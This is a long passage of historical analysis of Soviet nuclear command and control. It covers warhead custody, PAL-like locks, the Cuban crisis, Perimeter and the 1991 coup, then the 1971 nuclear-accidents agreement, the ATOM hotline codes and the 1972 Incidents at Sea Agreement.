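Better control can even make a government more patient. In the 1960s Soviet planners assumed that they might have to delegate the authority to launch. They then set out to build a command system that could get orders through during a nuclear attack. With such a system, the leadership could wait for explosions on Soviet soil before it replied, and had less need to rely on radar warnings or give junior officers the power to fire. This patience came mostly from hardened communications, however. A lock alone makes waiting riskier, because missile crews who have lost contact with Moscow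 cannot fire without the codes.

The Soviet answer to that problem was Perimeter, the system behind the "dead hand" stories. Its rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the launch order, which Blair (1993) reports came "complete with unlock codes". The locks tightened control in peacetime, but they also meant that in a war the Soviet Union would have to transmit the unlock codes automatically along with the launch order.

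On balance, the opponents described a real effect but applied it to a case that fit it poorly. Their argument would have been much stronger if the rival's weapons had already been assembled and ready to fire, and its leaders had kept them off alert only because they did not trust the crews.

### What the Soviet Union built

By the 1980s the Soviet Union had something like PALs. The political scientist Stephen Meyer concluded in 1985 that it had apparently installed them on its theatre weapons, which were shorter-range weapons for use in Europe and Asia, and had put comparable mechanical and electronic locks on its strategic weapons. Marshal V. F. Tolubko, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces until the mid-1980s, wrote around that time that modern Soviet missile systems performed PAL-like functions automatically. He reportedly also acknowledged that the Soviets had received the early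 American information.

Tolubko was in a position to know, but he also had a strong motive to say that his missiles were under firm control. Later descriptions, including Blair's account of Perimeter, support him on the main point. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a normal launch order that carried one code to prove it was genuine and separate codes to release the weapons. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* likewise distinguishes "authorizing" codes from "enabling" codes, and says that crews in some cases had to enter the enabling codes at the launch site. The enabling codes serve the same purpose as a PAL. But a block in a missile's launch equipment does not protect a warhead that has been removed from the missile, and the published descriptions do not establish how many Soviet warheads had internal locks.

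In September 1991 Gennady Pavlov, who had 30 years' experience with Soviet nuclear systems, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the country's 15,000 tactical weapons had fewer mechanical and electronic locks than its strategic ones. He thought seizure and unauthorized use were both possible. This doesn't contradict Meyer outright, because Pavlov didn't say the tactical weapons had no locks, but it suggests that coverage was patchy. These weapons most resembled the ones Kennedy had wanted to lock first, since they were small enough to move about and intended for the battlefield.

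It is harder to say whether the Soviet Union built its locks because of what the Americans had told it. The timing is consistent with that, since McNaughton spoke in 1962 and, by Podvig's account, blocking devices like PALs were absent from the first Soviet weapons and came "much later". But Podvig also gives a domestic explanation for the new interest in control. In the second half of the 1960s, rival missile design bureaus were fighting over which missiles to build, in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission settled on a strategy of absorbing an attack and then retaliating, which required a command system that could survive the attack. The designers also aimed to make unauthorized launches about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

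The Soviet Union did not need an American speech to do any of this. Its leadership also had its own reasons to keep weapons out of the hands of its officers, and had long relied on strict custody of the warheads to do so. Podvig's history does not mention the American disclosures. The Soviet record is fragmentary, so this omission does not rule out some influence, and if Tolubko did acknowledge the American information, then somebody in Moscow had paid attention to it.

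At most, the disclosures could have shown Soviet engineers that a coded lock was practical and that the American military had accepted one. That might have helped someone in Moscow who was already arguing for locks, but it would not have persuaded a government that did not want them. The United States seems to have demonstrated PALs to the British, who chose not to adopt the system even though they were close allies and could have had far more help. During the talks that led to the 1971 accidents agreement, American negotiators were ready to tell the Soviet Union more about PALs, but the Soviet delegation showed no interest, so the Americans did not share the information.

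## Soviet custody of warheads and Communist Party control of the military

Soviet negotiators may have cared little about American locks because Moscow already had other ways to stop its officers from using nuclear weapons. For years it kept most warheads apart from the crews who would fire them. Only the top leadership could release the warheads, and the Communist Party and the security police watched the officer corps. Soviet leaders imposed these controls partly to protect their own rule, but they also made the United States safer.

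### Who held the warheads

Early Soviet bombs were hard to misuse because they were stored as components that only specialized crews could assemble. For roughly the first decade, according to Podvig, the nuclear industry stored and assembled the weapons and would have delivered them to the troops. Stalin's security police, under Lavrenty Beria, had a strong hold on that industry. Their hold loosened after Stalin died in 1953 and his successors executed Beria. According to a CIA history of atomic intelligence, later purges of police officers left fewer of them in the nuclear complex.

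In 1958 the Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate took over the warheads. Stalin had created the directorate in 1947 to supervise nuclear tests, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *General Declares Russian Nukes Secure* (2007). The soldiers who now had custody were separate from those who manned the missiles and bombers. The directorate's staff would have brought the warheads out and fitted them once an order came.

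The security police, by then called the KGB, kept a role in warhead custody. The CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1963) reports, without evaluating them, the claims of a single informant whose knowledge ended in mid-1961. He said that KGB troops guarded the depots and escorted warheads to the units in special railway cars. Missiles and warheads were brought together only at a forward assembly point, after a decision to use them. The Party's Central Committee had to authorize the release through the defence minister, and no front commander had his own stock. The informant may not have known the whole arrangement, since he thought the army's artillery directorate ran the storage, but Podvig also describes warheads being stored separately from missiles and released on orders from the top.

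Under these rules, missile crews held only the missiles and custodians held only the warheads, so rebels in both groups would have had to conspire and get past the KGB to use a nuclear weapon. Separate storage therefore provided much of the protection of a PAL without any electronics. It also made the weapons slow to use, which Soviet planners could accept because they expected any nuclear war to follow a long crisis.

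Moscow was even stricter with its allies. East European armies received aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but Kramer found that the warheads stayed under sole Soviet control. Special Soviet troops ran about 16 storage sites in East Germany, and a senior East European officer recalled that nobody from his side could enter such sites. This arrangement avoided the problem that had led Kennedy to order locks.

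The two large exceptions were ships, whose crews took custody of their nuclear weapons when they sailed, and silos, where the custodians handed armed missiles over to the missile crews from the second half of the 1960s. The known accidents were concentrated on ships and in silos. Two silo missiles exploded in 1967, and three submarines sank with 25 nuclear weapons aboard. Podvig knows of no accident with the shorter-range weapons that stayed in storage, although the records are poor. Soviet bombers did not patrol with nuclear weapons, so they could not accidentally drop them the way American aircraft had.

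### From the leader to the missile crew

Once warheads sat on missiles, separate storage could no longer prevent an unauthorized launch, and the barriers had to be in the command system. Podvig and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reconstruct how an order would have travelled by the 1980s if the Soviet Union seemed to be under attack:

1. Satellites or radars detect missiles. The warning centres pass an alarm to the General Staff, the central command body of the armed forces, and duty officers there check it.
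2. The duty officer calls the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff over a closed network named Kavkaz. Each of the three has a terminal named Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase".
3. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command". This launches nothing. In peacetime the system physically cannot carry a launch order, and the preliminary command connects the links that let it do so.
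4. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
5. If the leaders decide to retaliate, the General Staff sends out the launch order, together with the authorizing and enabling codes.
6. The crews carry out the launch. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, from the Federation of American Scientists, the General Staff could also fire missiles directly from its own command centres.

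The 2001 book describes another barrier. The system would accept a launch order only after the early-warning network had produced a "missile attack" signal. A first strike would have required somebody at the central command post to generate that signal by hand, on the orders of both the leader and the defence minister. Podvig considers it almost certain that the Party's General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

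These steps make the 1983 false alarm look less dangerous than it does in most accounts. The alarm apparently went up the chain of command automatically, whatever Petrov thought. Podvig finds no sign that the General Staff considered acting on it, and at that stage the alarm could have led to a preliminary command at most.

Control of the weapons depended on officers' judgement as well as on codes. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. One division obeyed, but the rest decided the order was a mistake. Their decision was fortunate, though it might have alarmed a planner who worried about whether the weapons would work when needed.

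The barriers restrained the crews more than the generals. According to FAS, the General Staff held the unlock and launch codes and could start an attack with or without political permission. Podvig writes that the preliminary command required the national leadership's approval. The two accounts are hard to reconcile for an ordinary launch, but in either case Soviet leaders had to worry about the loyalty of the people who held the codes.

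### Political officers, the KGB and Marshal Zhukov

The Party had several ways of watching those people. Political officers served beside the commanders and ran the troops' indoctrination. They answered to the Main Political Administration, which belonged to the Defence Ministry but was also a department of the Party's Central Committee. The KGB had "special departments" in the forces. Their official job was to catch spies, but FAS's *Special Departments in the Armed Forces* describes much wider political surveillance. The departments also handled officers' security clearances, so they could end a career. Almost all senior officers were also Party members, subject to Party discipline.

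Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War, tested these arrangements in 1957. That June, rivals in the leadership tried to remove Khrushchev. Zhukov, then defence minister, provided military transport to bring Khrushchev's supporters to Moscow, according to *The Anti-Party Group*, an article on the episode. The supporters outvoted the plotters, and Khrushchev's side rewarded Zhukov with a full seat on the Presidium, the Party's top decision-making body, which no career soldier had held before. In October Zhukov made an official visit to Yugoslavia, and by the end of that month he was no longer defence minister.

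The Central Committee accused Zhukov of eliminating Party control in the armed forces, building a personality cult around himself and being prone to "adventurism" in foreign policy. CIA's *Party-Military Relations in the USSR and the Fall of Marshal Zhukov* (1959), however, concluded that he never challenged the Party's authority over the army as a whole. He thought political officers wasted training time, apparently issued a secret order against criticizing commanders' work at Party meetings, and tried to run the political directorate like any other branch of his ministry. That was more power than the Party would allow a man who also commanded the army. After he fell, the directorate said it would more than double officers' classroom hours in political theory.

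Western scholars disagreed about what such episodes meant. Kolkowicz (1966), in *The Soviet Army and the Communist Party*, saw two institutions in conflict. He argued that the Party had dominated the army under Stalin, but that complex weapons were turning expendable commanders into technocrats it could not easily replace. William Odom disagreed, arguing that officers and Party officials shared the same values and that the army was an administrative arm of the Party. When disputes arose, he thought, there were officers and officials on both sides. Colton (1979), in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority*, also rejected a simple split between Party and army, noting that Stalin's purges had struck both political officers and commanders. He thought the army could have taken a much larger part in politics than it did, so its obedience needed explaining.

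Perlmutter and LeoGrande (1982), in *The Party in Uniform*, argued that each man had described a different part of the relationship. That is probably right, but Colton's account best fits the handling of warheads. Zhukov had already lost the support of the other top commanders when he fell, so his removal was hardly a conflict between the army and the Party. Within about a year the leadership gave the warheads to the Defence Ministry, which it would not have done if it regarded the army as an enemy, though it still had the KGB guard them.

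The dispute also affects how much a rival's advice could achieve. If Kolkowicz was right, Soviet leaders had a strong motive to install locks, and their generals had a motive to resist. If Odom was right, locks were mainly useful against the occasional unstable officer, and nobody in Moscow would have felt much urgency to install them.

### Warheads in Cuba, 1962

In October 1962, the Soviet Union had nuclear warheads in Cuba, thousands of miles from Moscow, and the United States might invade the island within days. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group at George Washington University, counts 36 warheads ashore for medium-range missiles and 98 for short-range weapons. Another 24 stayed on the ship that brought them.

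The 12th Main Directorate kept custody of the warheads even in Cuba, where Nikolai Beloborodov, then a colonel, was in charge. Beloborodov recalls in *The War was Averted* that specialists secretly placed explosives on the first ship so that he and the captain could sink it if an enemy captured it. Beloborodov carried the key to the controls. In Cuba, his officers gave and received orders in person rather than by radio or telephone.

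Moscow had fewer physical controls over the weapons themselves. Kramer found that the nuclear weapons in Cuba had no technical safeguards, while the National Security Archive believes that the medium-range missiles needed codes from Moscow. Those codes may only have shown that an order was genuine. Podvig describes codes of this kind from the period, which units checked against copies they already held. Either way, nothing physical stopped Soviet troops from firing the short-range weapons.

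It is unclear whether General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had permission to use short-range nuclear weapons without further orders from Moscow. In September 1962 the defence ministry drafted an order that would have let him use them against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, but Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, never signed it. Kramer concludes that Pliyev had no such authority. But General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given commanders this authority orally before they left.

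On 26 October Pliyev told Moscow that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and he asked for authority to prepare the short-range missiles for launch. Moscow refused both requests. The next day, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) "categorically" repeated that Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, could not use nuclear weapons without orders. Beloborodov remembers that his men moved some warheads closer to distant units after 22 October, so they may have acted without Moscow's permission.

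No one fired a nuclear weapon, and Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain to do it against orders. But the Americans never invaded, so the rules were not tested in the hardest case. The National Security Archive thinks that in an invasion the short-range weapons would in all likelihood have been fired in the first salvo. Beloborodov and his fellow officers discussed what they would do and saw no way to repel a massive landing without nuclear weapons, though they trusted that it would not come to that.

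Fidel Castro was harder for Moscow to control than its own general. He had urged a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. In November Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, promised the Cubans that they would eventually take over the remaining weapons, whose nuclear warheads Washington had not noticed. Mikoyan changed his mind after Castro ordered his gunners to shoot at American aircraft and told his UN representative that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons. He told Castro that an "unpublished law" forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons, an explanation he had himself suggested to Moscow. The last warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

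McNaughton gave his speech about American locks less than three weeks later. Kramer argues that the crisis taught Soviet leaders to want technical devices as well as strict procedures, especially for weapons abroad. If he is right, they had a reason to listen, though they already had the motive from their own experience. Custody troops, police and separate storage also gave them most of the control they wanted from a lock. An American description of a PAL would have been most useful for the remaining gap, a weapon far from Moscow in the hands of troops who expected to die without it.

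### Central control and Perimeter

When only a few leaders at the top can order a launch, an enemy may be able to prevent any retaliation by killing them, a danger specialists call decapitation. Leaders who fear this may launch early, while they are still alive.

Soviet planners responded with backup command posts and many separate communication channels, one of which was Perimeter. A reserve command post could issue a launch order if the leaders had authorized it during the crisis, probably along with the preliminary command, if the post had lost contact with them and with the central command post, and if sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Perimeter's rockets would then take off, and silo missiles could launch on their signal without the crews doing anything.

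How much of this was automatic is still disputed. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and that machines did the rest. According to the 2001 book, designers planned a version that would launch by itself unless somebody stopped it within a set time, but dropped it because of the risk that nobody would be able to stop it. Podvig, citing Soviet documents, writes that the leadership never gave the automatic mode enough support and that the system never ran in that mode.

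Podvig has the better evidence on that point, but he does not know how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. Even in his account, the Soviet government did not trust its colonels with a single warhead, yet it arranged for a few officers in a bunker to order a nuclear strike after the leaders were killed. This was safe only if the leaders did not give their authorization too readily and the sensors and communications did not fail at the same time.

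A proposal in the 1980s called for switching on the automatic mode in a crisis and telling the United States, so that Washington would see no point in killing the Soviet leaders. Moscow did not adopt the proposal, and it never tried to explain its command procedures to the Americans, even though those procedures favoured waiting for proof of an attack. Washington read the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. Moscow could have explained its procedures without revealing any codes, and doing so might have helped. But Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed the explanation, since they were very sceptical of Moscow's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

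### The August 1991 coup

At 16:32 on 18 August 1991, the officers who looked after Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase lost their communications. The Soviet president was on holiday at Foros in Crimea, and a group of senior officials had come to remove him from power. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) reconstructs the events from evidence that Soviet prosecutors collected. The senior officer on duty, Vladimir Kirillov, asked what was wrong. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told him that the lines would be down for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. Kirillov also asked a KGB general, who told him it was none of his business.

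In Moscow, duty staff told Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's terminal, that a rockslide had cut the cable. He had heard about the new "Emergency Committee" on the radio that morning and suspected another cause. The General Staff ordered the briefcase back to Moscow. Its crew flew there on the evening of 19 August with a terminal whose memory somebody had erased.

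The other two briefcases belonged to the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, who both supported the coup. During the crisis, the physicist Roald Sagdeyev told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the chief of staff could launch strategic weapons by combining Gorbachev's codes with Yazov's. Sagdeyev thought the plotters had probably obtained both sets.

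The later evidence is more reassuring. According to Tsypkin, after Gorbachev's briefcase vanished, operators in Moscow deactivated the other two. There is no evidence that anyone gave one to Gennady Yanayev, the vice-president who had claimed Gorbachev's place. The commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force doubted the coup would succeed and reportedly agreed to block any nuclear orders from the plotters.

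Nobody had disabled the arsenal, though. Boldyrev testified that command and control could not work without the president's terminal. But the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission said the General Staff could retaliate without the president. Both statements may be true if Boldyrev was describing the normal procedure and the General Staff had another one for emergencies.

The technical barriers made it very hard for one faction to take over the strategic weapons, but they did not protect Gorbachev himself. The KGB controlled his telephones and guards, and it cut him off within minutes. The briefcase officers and their superiors complied, which Tsypkin attributes to decades of fear of the secret police. The Party had used the KGB to keep generals from seizing the state's weapons, but in 1991 the KGB helped take them from the state's lawful leader. Better locks would not have prevented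 that, because anyone with the code can open them. Gorbachev's successor, Boris Yeltsin, broke the KGB into several agencies, and Vladimir Putin later kept the president's communications and bodyguards outside the control of the KGB's main successor.

Central control also depended on the state's ability to pay for it. A paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States describes how Russian nuclear installations lost power in the 1990s because of unpaid bills. Thieves disrupted operations seven times in the autumn of 1996 by stealing communications cable for its metal. The CIA warned that technical safeguards were failing for lack of maintenance, and that the General Staff might no longer be the only body with the unlock codes.

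## The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. They aimed to limit missiles and missile defences, but in the early sessions the American and Soviet delegations also raised the danger of accidental war. According to the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the delegations set up two working groups, one on what the governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline. Both groups had drafts ready by the summer of 1971, and the two governments signed the agreements in Washington on 30 September, eight months before SALT produced any limits on weapons.

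### What each side wanted

The Americans mainly wanted a procedure for reporting accidents. On 9 July 1970 Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that he did not expect the technical side of notification to cause much trouble. The US government was wary of anything more ambitious, and in May it had made its delegation revise a draft statement that might have seemed to suggest joint systems for dealing with accidental or unauthorized launches.

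Moscow also wanted to cover "provocative" attacks, in which a third country tries to set the two superpowers against each other. If such a country secretly fired a missile at San Francisco from a submarine, Washington might blame Moscow and retaliate. Fast notification would help in this case, as it would after an accidental Soviet launch, because Moscow would need to say at once that it had not ordered an attack.

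But the Soviet proposal went beyond notification. At a concert in Vienna, Vladimir Semyonov, the head of the Soviet delegation, handed a note about it to his American counterpart, Gerard Smith. Kissinger told Dobrynin that the note seemed almost to suggest an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts. Kissinger's record of the conversation is in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, an official collection of American documents.

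China was the obvious candidate, since Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. The State Department's *Index* to its papers on the talks lists "provocative attacks" under China. In June 1970 Kissinger reported to Nixon that Moscow wanted to limit missile defences to those against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside this, according to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

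The United States had good reasons to refuse. Nixon wanted better relations with Beijing, which would have seen the clause as a threat. Britain and France also had nuclear weapons and might have wondered whether the clause was aimed at them too. Kissinger told Dobrynin that the proposed cooperation would be "a significant change in the international environment".

Dobrynin said that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording, that he had had his own doubts about it, and that Moscow would drop it if necessary, although an agreement on provocative attack was what mattered politically. Kissinger replied that Nixon had read the note with great care and thought such an important matter belonged at a higher level than SALT. He then pressed for a summit that year. He seems to have wanted to keep the idea out of the agreement while using Moscow's interest in it to get a meeting.

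Disagreement over missile limits delayed the accident measures for another year. In July 1970 the Soviet Union offered to reach agreement at Vienna on missile defences and preventing accidental war, and to leave offensive missiles for later. Kissinger refused to separate defensive from offensive weapons. The Soviet Union was still building heavy missiles, and he feared that limiting only defences would leave American missiles exposed to a first strike.

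In January 1971, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, the White House offered Dobrynin a compromise: an agreement on defences, a commitment to keep negotiating over offensive weapons, and a freeze on new intercontinental missiles in the meantime. This probably made it easier to proceed with the accident measures. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) records Nixon's decision that August to conclude them without waiting for the rest of SALT. He chose an executive agreement, which does not need a Senate vote, but he wanted officials to consult Congress and the allies before anyone signed.

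Kissinger had secretly visited Beijing the month before. The preamble to the final text includes an assurance that the agreement is "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country".

### What the articles require

The agreement has nine short articles. In article 1 each side promises to guard against accidental and unauthorized use of its own weapons.

Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon is involved must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. The article does not require either side to build missiles that it can destroy in flight.

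Under article 3, each side must tell the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with those systems or their communications. This duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 4 requires advance notice of a planned missile launch only if the missile will go beyond national territory in the direction of the other side.

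Article 5 covers other "unexplained nuclear incidents". During one, each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation, and may offer or request information. An attack by an unknown third country would count as such an incident, so the article keeps the useful part of the Soviet idea about provocative attacks without requiring joint action or naming an enemy.

The two countries send urgent messages over the hotline and can send others by any channel. The remaining articles provide for consultations and set no end date for the agreement.

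For most of these duties, the government that would have to make the report also judges whether one is required. The agreement was in force when the Arkansas missile explosion happened in 1980, but the US government could reasonably have decided that an accident deep inside its own territory created no risk of war with the Soviet Union. By the same reasoning, a government could stay silent about a stolen warhead if it believed the thieves could not detonate it.

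### The promise about safeguards

Article 1 requires each government "to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary" its existing precautions against accidental and unauthorized use. Each government decides what is necessary for both maintaining and improving them, since the official summary, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, refers to measures that "each considers necessary to maintain and improve" them. The article's wording alone could also be read as a firm duty to maintain the precautions and a looser duty to improve them.

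Probably no one could have proved a breach, because the text does not describe the existing arrangements, set a standard for them, or give either side a right to inspect anything. In 1991 Pavlov said that Soviet tactical weapons had fewer locks than strategic ones. That was compatible with article 1 as long as Moscow thought the locks sufficient. The American weapons in Greece or Turkey that still had no locks in 1974 were similarly compatible with it.

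Those weapons also suggest why Washington might not have wanted a stricter clause. If the agreement had required coded locks on every weapon stationed abroad, the United States would have violated it from the first day. Checking compliance would also have meant letting the other side's engineers look inside warheads.

The agreement also did not provide for sharing methods of building good locks for nuclear weapons, such as permissive action links (PALs). The American negotiators could have helped, but the Soviet delegation did not want to hear about PALs.

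The promise was also poor evidence that the other side was careful. A government with bad safeguards and no plans to improve them could sign it as easily as one with excellent safeguards, because signing had no downside for either. The 2024 statement by the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons has the same weakness.

Article 1 could still be useful in smaller ways. An official who wanted money for better locks could cite an international obligation when his own generals objected, though there is no clear evidence that anyone in Moscow did so. Together with the article on consultations, it also made each side's safeguards something the other could legitimately ask about. After 1971 a Soviet official could still refuse to answer an American question about them, but it was harder to dismiss the question as spying because his government had agreed that the subject mattered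 to both countries.

### Six coded messages

The duties to notify were more definite than the promise about safeguards, and the two governments later found ways to carry them out faster. *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (Drennon, 1977), a Pentagon paper for the White House, estimated that an approved message of two or three sentences could go to Moscow within five minutes. Messages from Moscow had taken about ten minutes to translate. These delays mattered because a missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

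A protocol of 30 September 1976, in force from March 1977, replaced the opening message with a code word and a number. Each side held the full text that the number stood for, so nobody had to draft or translate it.

| Message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | There has been an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
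| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with warning systems or their communications |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent a missile without a nuclear weapon beyond the sender's territory |
| ATOM 555 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident, and the sender asks the other side to clarify its actions |
| ATOM 666 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident, and the sender wants to prevent misreading of its own actions |

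The sender uses messages 222, 333 and 555 to request urgent clarification, and the protocol requires the recipient to send what information it has. The recipient replies to the other messages as it thinks necessary.

The code saves time only on the first message. If Moscow sent ATOM 111 after an accidental launch, Washington would still need to know how many missiles were coming, where they would land and whether they were armed. A government that had launched a surprise attack could also send ATOM 111, hoping to delay retaliation.

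### Silence about accidents

Neither government is known to have sent any of the six messages. Drennon wrote that the hotline had been used little since 1967, but also that presidents had chosen not to disclose their use of it beyond that year's exchanges. Some notices may therefore have stayed secret.

The false alarm of 1983 looks like the kind of case that article 3 was written for. Moscow could have sent ATOM 222, but there is no sign that it did. The General Staff apparently never considered acting on the alarm, so it could have argued that no risk of war had arisen. An inquiry would also have revealed to the Americans that Soviet warning satellites made mistakes. Washington would have replied that it had launched nothing, but this would have proved little, because it would have said the same during a real attack.

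The Soviet Union habitually hid its accidents. When one of its missile submarines sank in the Pacific in 1968, Moscow did not announce the loss. The United States secretly found the wreck and raised part of it in 1974. A government that reports such an accident may be telling its rival where to look for its weapons and codes, and it gets nothing under article 2 in return for that risk.

The Soviet government was also secretive about civilian accidents. In April 1986 it said nothing publicly about the explosion at the Chernobyl power station until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. The 1971 agreement did not apply, since a reactor is not a weapon. That October, when a Soviet missile submarine caught fire in the Atlantic, Gorbachev informed Reagan before it sank. The criticism he had received over Chernobyl probably influenced him more than the 1971 agreement did.

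### The agreements that followed

On 22 June 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war that revived, in a weaker form, the idea of acting together against nuclear dangers from elsewhere. It committed the United States to talk about third countries but not to act against them. *Prevention of Nuclear War* says the two countries must consult each other if there is a danger of nuclear confrontation between them or with any other country. They may inform the United Nations and other governments about these talks, and nothing in the agreement affects their obligations to allies.

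The agreement soon ran into trouble during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Brezhnev threatened to send troops to the Middle East alone if the United States would not join him, and Washington raised the alert level of its forces without first consulting Moscow. According to a State Department record, American officials proposed warning Moscow that unilateral steps concerning the agreement could cause disputes over its "meaning and purpose".

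France reached its own agreement with Moscow on accidental and unauthorized use in July 1976, and Britain did so in October 1977. Both agreements broadly followed the 1971 model, in which each side made promises about its own safeguards and accepted duties to notify the other.

The most practical successor was the agreement of 15 September 1987 on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which reaffirmed the 1971 obligations and set up a centre in each capital. Each government controls its own centre, according to the text circulated by the United Nations, so there was no joint headquarters. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry. Their staff work around the clock and exchange notices in fixed formats, which leaves little to translate and makes omissions obvious.

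The hotline was for rare messages between leaders, while the centres handled routine business. In May 1988 the two governments agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. This closed the gap in article 4 by requiring notice whichever way the missile flew. The 1988 agreement, reprinted by Russian Life (2009), also reaffirmed the 1971 obligations.

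Arms control treaties then gave the centres much more to do. *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* describes additional American links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine for two of these treaties. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, the two sides exchanged about 25,000 notices before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. These notices were easier to send than an accident report because they followed a schedule, both sides had to send them, and sending one did not mean admitting a mistake.

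The 1971 and 1973 agreements, the French and British ones, and those of 1987 and 1988 all appear to remain in force in 2026, as there is no public sign that any party has withdrawn. But the centres have lost much of their work because New START expired in February 2026. When Russia suspended that treaty, it said it would continue to give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

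## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The 1971 agreement dealt with nuclear accidents, which were rare and which neither government liked to report. Encounters between American and Soviet warships were far more common, and the crews sometimes endangered each other on purpose. In May 1972 the two governments agreed on rules for these encounters and a yearly meeting where naval officers would review violations.

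### Collisions and mock attacks

In the 1950s most of the dangerous encounters took place in the air, where American aircraft gathered intelligence along the edge of the Soviet Union. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, explain that the encounters shifted to the sea in the 1960s, when the Soviet navy began to operate far from home and sent out more intelligence ships. Captains on both sides "shouldered" (deliberately bumped) each other's ships, aimed weapons at them in mock attacks, and shone searchlights at their bridges. Pilots flew low over the decks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes at the carrier USS *Essex* and crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another. The whole crew died, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

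A year earlier, on 10 May 1967, the destroyer USS *Walker* was trying to keep Soviet ships from cutting across the path of the carrier USS *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan. A carrier has to hold a steady course while its aircraft take off and land, so a ship that crosses its path can stop the flying. In the Naval Historical Foundation's account, one observer counted fourteen times that a Soviet destroyer came within 100 yards, including two within fifty feet. At 11:06 the Soviet ship was about 35 feet from *Walker*'s starboard side and still closing. The officer on watch told the crew over the loudspeaker to stand by for a collision and sounded the alarm. The two ships then struck. American histories long named the Soviet ship as the *Besslednyi*, but it was the *Veskii*, as Streifer and Sabitov (2020) explain in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, citing her captain's account in a Vladivostok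 newspaper.

Ships of the two navies collided again the next day. The damage was limited to dents and broken guardrails. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, thinks both collisions were probably accidents. The political reaction was more alarming. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that future instructions to American captains include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, replied that it was not hard to imagine what might happen if warships began shooting at each other when they collided.

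The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason it accepted. Earlier in 1970 a Soviet exercise had put more than 200 ships to sea, and when forces that large operate close together, a collision between two ships could draw in others. During the negotiations a Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that his admirals worried about their inexperienced young captains. By then Soviet intelligence ships were also operating off the American coasts, where they were as easy to harass as American ones off the Soviet Union.

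### The rules

Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two short rounds and kept the talks low-profile, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Gorshkov and the American navy secretary, John Warner, signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's summit in Moscow.

The agreement commits both navies to the international rules for avoiding collisions. Those rules determine which of two ships must give way, but they do not fully cover a ship assigned to follow another. The agreement therefore adds that a surveillance ship must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision and must not "embarrass" the ship it is watching, a naval term for hampering its movements. Captains must not hinder the other side's formations and must keep well clear of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies.

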